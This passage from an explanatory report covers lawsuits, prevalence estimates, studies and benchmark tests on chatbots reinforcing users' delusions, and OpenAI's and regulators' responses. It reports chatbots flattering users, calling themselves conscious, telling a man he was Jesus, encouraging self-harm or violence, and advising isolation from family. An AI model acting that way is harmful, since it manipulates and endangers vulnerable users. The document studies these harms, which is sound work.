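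More suits were filed over the summer. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In July, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, described a suit alleging that ChatGPT had stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later killed herself.

*ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reported another case that September. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, had used ChatGPT for meal planning and investment tips until a manic episode turned his conversations to religion. He alleges that ChatGPT told him he was Jesus Christ, later spoke as Jesus, and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A wellness check saved his life.

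Law360's July article *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* almost certainly describes Lines's suit, though its summary doesn't name the plaintiff. The alleged defect is a lack of safeguards, and Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, links the case to disability rights as well as product liability. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). By Lines's own account, the mania came before the religious conversations, so ChatGPT would have worsened an existing illness rather than started one.

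The California state cases have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined 12 of them, including Brooks's and the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them all until another judge could take over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by a hearing on 24 July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers said the number could soon reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

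In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The states' case may be easier to prove than the private plaintiffs' claims, because a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public without showing exactly why one person became ill.

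As of December 2026, there is no known verdict or finding of liability in any of these cases. The rulings so far concern procedure, and the claims about what ChatGPT did to each plaintiff remain allegations.

### What case reports can and cannot show

Brooks's complete transcript shows the order of events and the chatbot's exact words without relying on his memory. ChatGPT praised his ideas before he believed in them, and it invented the successful tests. In most of the lawsuits, the public has seen only the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to quote. OpenAI filed full transcripts in the Raine case under seal.

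Case reports can't show how often this happens. Hill and Freedman found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit, and lawyers choose clients who have suffered serious harm. People who had the same conversation and laughed it off rarely contact reporters or lawyers. The same few cases also appear in several sources, so counting every account would overstate the number of known cases. Brooks, for example, appears in a newspaper investigation, Adler's analysis, a lawsuit and a review of cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues.

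No one can know, also, what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. Ms. A might have become psychotic that week anyway, given the stimulant and the lost sleep. Lines was already manic. It is harder to imagine Brooks coming to the same belief another way, since he had no psychiatric history and ChatGPT supplied most of the story. Of these cases, his best supports the view that a chatbot can cause such a belief, though he was also using cannabis and barely sleeping by the end.

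## How common the problem is and whether safeguards work

### OpenAI's estimate

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). On that figure, 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people.

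OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis or mania in what people typed, which can't show when their symptoms began or what caused them, so its figure is not a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill. It could include both a woman with long-standing bipolar disorder who used ChatGPT during a manic week and a man who came to believe a chatbot's inventions. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic in any given week, whether or not they use a chatbot.

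Many of the 560,000 may not be psychotic or manic. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.01 percent of users are affected, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 who are affected and about 600 of the 999,900 who are not. That makes 690 flags, or about 0.07 percent of users, but only about one flag in eight is correct. Most of the flags are wrong even though the detector rarely misclassifies anyone, because unaffected users outnumber affected ones by about 10,000 to one.

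These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post gives no real ones, so the true proportion could be much higher or lower. The estimate could also be too low, since people can be delusional without showing it in their messages, and a weekly figure misses those who fall ill in other weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) mentions comparable rates of severe distortion of reality in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It advises caution with both companies' figures, because the definitions are broad and nobody can yet separate delusions that a chatbot caused from those it worsened or coincided with.

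### The skeptics' case

Skeptics argue that chatbots seldom make healthy people psychotic and that most cases involve people who were already ill. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to quantify this by surveying his readers. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports that 1.7 percent of the 4,156 respondents said they or someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant family, co-workers and the respondent's 100 closest friends.

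Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 people close to them, which gives 77 cases among 623,400 people, or roughly one in 8,000. He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year. To check the method, he also asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael, and the answers were near the known rates.

He then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly enough:

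- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had picked up strange ideas from the chatbot but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no reported risk factor and became fully psychotic.

Counting only the last six, he put the strict rate at about one in 100,000 a year.

Alexander offers these as order-of-magnitude guesses, and the strict one is especially uncertain because it rests on six secondhand descriptions. It is too high if readers didn't know about a friend's earlier illness. But excluding everyone obsessed with conspiracy theories may make it too low, since many of them never become psychotic. The check with twins and Michaels is clever but limited, because a friend's name is much easier to notice than a delusion the friend keeps quiet about.

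Still, other evidence suggests severe cases are uncommon. Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, never saw the wave of patients he had expected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Case notes will miss some patients, since a psychiatrist who doesn't ask about chatbots may never hear about them.

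A low rate can still mean many people. Alexander's strict rate would mean about 8,000 new cases a year among 800 million users, and his loose rate would mean about 80,000.

Another is that a chatbot can harm someone who was already vulnerable, and Alexander's own account helps explain how. In bipolar disorder, lost sleep is both a symptom of mania and a trigger for it. He suggests that delusions may work the same way in some people. For example, a man who comes to believe he is the Messiah might get excited, stop sleeping and think less clearly, which would make him more delusional. A chatbot that makes an odd belief slightly stronger could set off an episode that the person might otherwise have avoided.

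*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that a disproportionate number of AI psychosis cases are first episodes, which is some evidence that the cases are not mainly relapses. This doesn't refute the skeptics, because everyone with a psychotic illness has a first episode at some point. The skeptics are probably right that most of the people affected had some earlier vulnerability, but the chatbot could still have made a difference to them.

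### Chat logs and experiments

Moore and colleagues examined chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. Many of the participants came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The researchers wrote 28 labels for user and chatbot behavior, then used a language model to apply them to every message. The model's labels matched the majority view of human raters on 78 percent of a test sample.

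The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages, or more than 80 percent according to another passage of the paper. In 37.5 percent of messages, they attributed grand significance to users or their ideas, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. The overall rate is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers also counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophancy, and chatbots give those in all sorts of harmless conversations.

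The chatbots also claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 percent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages, and conversations went on about twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 percent. It did worse on violence towards others, which it discouraged in only 17 percent of cases and encouraged in a third, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17 percent too.

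The study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which of these behaviors are dangerous. Romantic messages might keep people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway might receive more of them. GPT-4o accounted for 81 percent of the identifiable chats, but it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period.

Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models' answers with people's and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the writer wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

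The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people the advice came from an AI did not protect them from these effects.

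Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. OpenAI had the same problem in its April 2025 A/B test, where users liked the sycophantic model.

The experiments were about quarrels, not delusions, and measured people's views immediately after the conversation. They also compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. But they show that a chatbot's agreement can make ordinary people surer of themselves after one short conversation, far less than the roughly 300 hours Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT.

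### Tests with delusional users

Researchers test chatbots with simulated users because it would be unethical to run such experiments on people who are becoming psychotic. Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man who is stressed, isolated and sleepless, and who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated his messages as a possible clinical problem on day 3, which the researchers consider premature. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Each model had only one conversation, and the script continued regardless of the model's advice, so small differences in timing mean little.

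Nicholls and colleagues gave five models a long conversation in which a researcher had played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They tested each model with further messages from Lee, for example about stopping his medication. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, was the riskiest. Even when it had not been given the earlier conversation, it responded to the user's proposal to cut off his family by advising him to block their texts, change his phone number and move if necessary. ChatGPT had given Burback similar advice.

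*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models and uses real chat logs instead of a simulated user. Each model writes the next reply to 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs. A second model then judges whether the reply shows behavior the researchers class as delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a narrower test, covering only GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they used the actual ChatGPT interface. Most researchers instead test models through the API, the connection software developers use, which can give quite different results. A language model played the user in 14 scenarios, and two research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies.

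| Test | What it measured | GPT-4o | Later OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Negative behavior per reply, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions | Three times the GPT-5 level | GPT-5: one third of the GPT-4o level |
| Sterna and colleagues | First day the model treated the messages as a possible clinical problem | Day 22 | GPT-5.1 Instant: day 7; GPT-5.1 Thinking: day 14 |
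| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk score, from 0 to 3 | 1.51 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12 |
| Moore and colleagues, *DelusionEval* | Replies with delusional behavior | 50.3% | GPT-5.4: 15.6% |

The later OpenAI models did better in all four tests. This is fairly strong evidence of real improvement, since the teams used different users, graders and measures. But the 15.6 percent in *DelusionEval* is not the rate in everyday use, because its excerpts come from conversations that had already gone wrong.

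Progress across the industry has been uneven. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, showed delusional behavior in 32 percent of replies, while one version of xAI's Grok 4.20, from 2026, did so in about 70 percent.

The tests gave different results for long conversations. In *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior by about four percentage points. In the test with Lee, GPT-4o also became riskier as the conversation got longer, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. Lee's delusions grow more blatant as his story goes on, which may have made the danger easier to detect than it is in real logs.

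### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI changed GPT-5 in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wanted the model to avoid affirming beliefs that might reflect mental illness, to respond calmly and kindly, and to suggest professional help where appropriate. An automated grader rated the new version as complying with OpenAI's desired behavior in 92 percent of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the version released on 15 August.

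Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August therefore did not solve the problem. A week after its launch, GPT-5 failed nearly three-quarters of the hard cases by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to produce bad responses, so the model did not fail that often in ordinary use. OpenAI's post doesn't give GPT-4o's score on the test, so the results can't show whether the August GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o.

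Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 was better but still had serious faults. Kirgis and colleagues found that it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Nicholls and colleagues created the conversation with Lee in September 2025, using GPT-5 Instant in ordinary ChatGPT. The chatbot called itself Anima, claimed that it was becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

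OpenAI also had clinicians compare the October version with GPT-4o on 677 responses to difficult conversations. They found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the October version, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was acceptable.

The clinicians' result is less impressive than the jump from 27 to 92 percent, but I would give it more weight if it came from outside the company.

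OpenAI chose the conversations, defined the desired behavior, trained the model to produce it and built the automated grader, so some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The company also estimates that undesired responses in challenging real conversations fell by 65 percent, which outsiders can't check without its data. In their chat-log study, Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers.

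OpenAI also reminds users to take a break during long sessions, but it has given no figures for the reminders' effect. A reminder might have helped Brooks sleep, but if a user returns to the same conversation the next morning, it still contains everything that led the chatbot astray. The chatbot's own advice may matter more, but neither GPT-5.1 model in the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues ever told the user to step away from the chatbot.

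OpenAI also began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This could protect someone who had switched back to GPT-4o if ChatGPT detected the problem, but OpenAI doesn't report in its post how often it does. A more sensitive detector will miss fewer people who need help but will interrupt many users who are well, for the same reason that most flags in the example above were wrong.

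On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, six months after it first tried to do so. Paying customers could no longer go back to GPT-4o when a newer model questioned their beliefs. The removal probably made ChatGPT safer, because GPT-4o did much worse in the tests, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. It cannot have ended the problem, because Ms. A relapsed while using GPT-5 and other companies' models also reinforce delusions.

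Making a chatbot less sycophantic can also make it colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations with a persistent simulated user. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. A person in distress may leave a chatbot like that for a more agreeable one. But a chatbot can be less sycophantic and still be warm. In the test with Lee, the safer models often drew on the warmth of the earlier conversation to persuade him to seek help.

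### Official demands

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their requests included independent audits and notifying users who had received such harmful responses. The letter created no legal duty, but some states have since gone to court, including eight that sued OpenAI in October 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders do not require the companies to change their products, and they do not focus on adults like Brooks.

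Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

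SB 243 does not require companies to test for sycophancy or to stop a chatbot from endorsing delusions. Its main protection for adults is a notice that the chatbot is an AI. That notice would have done little for Brooks, who knew he was talking to ChatGPT and still believed it.
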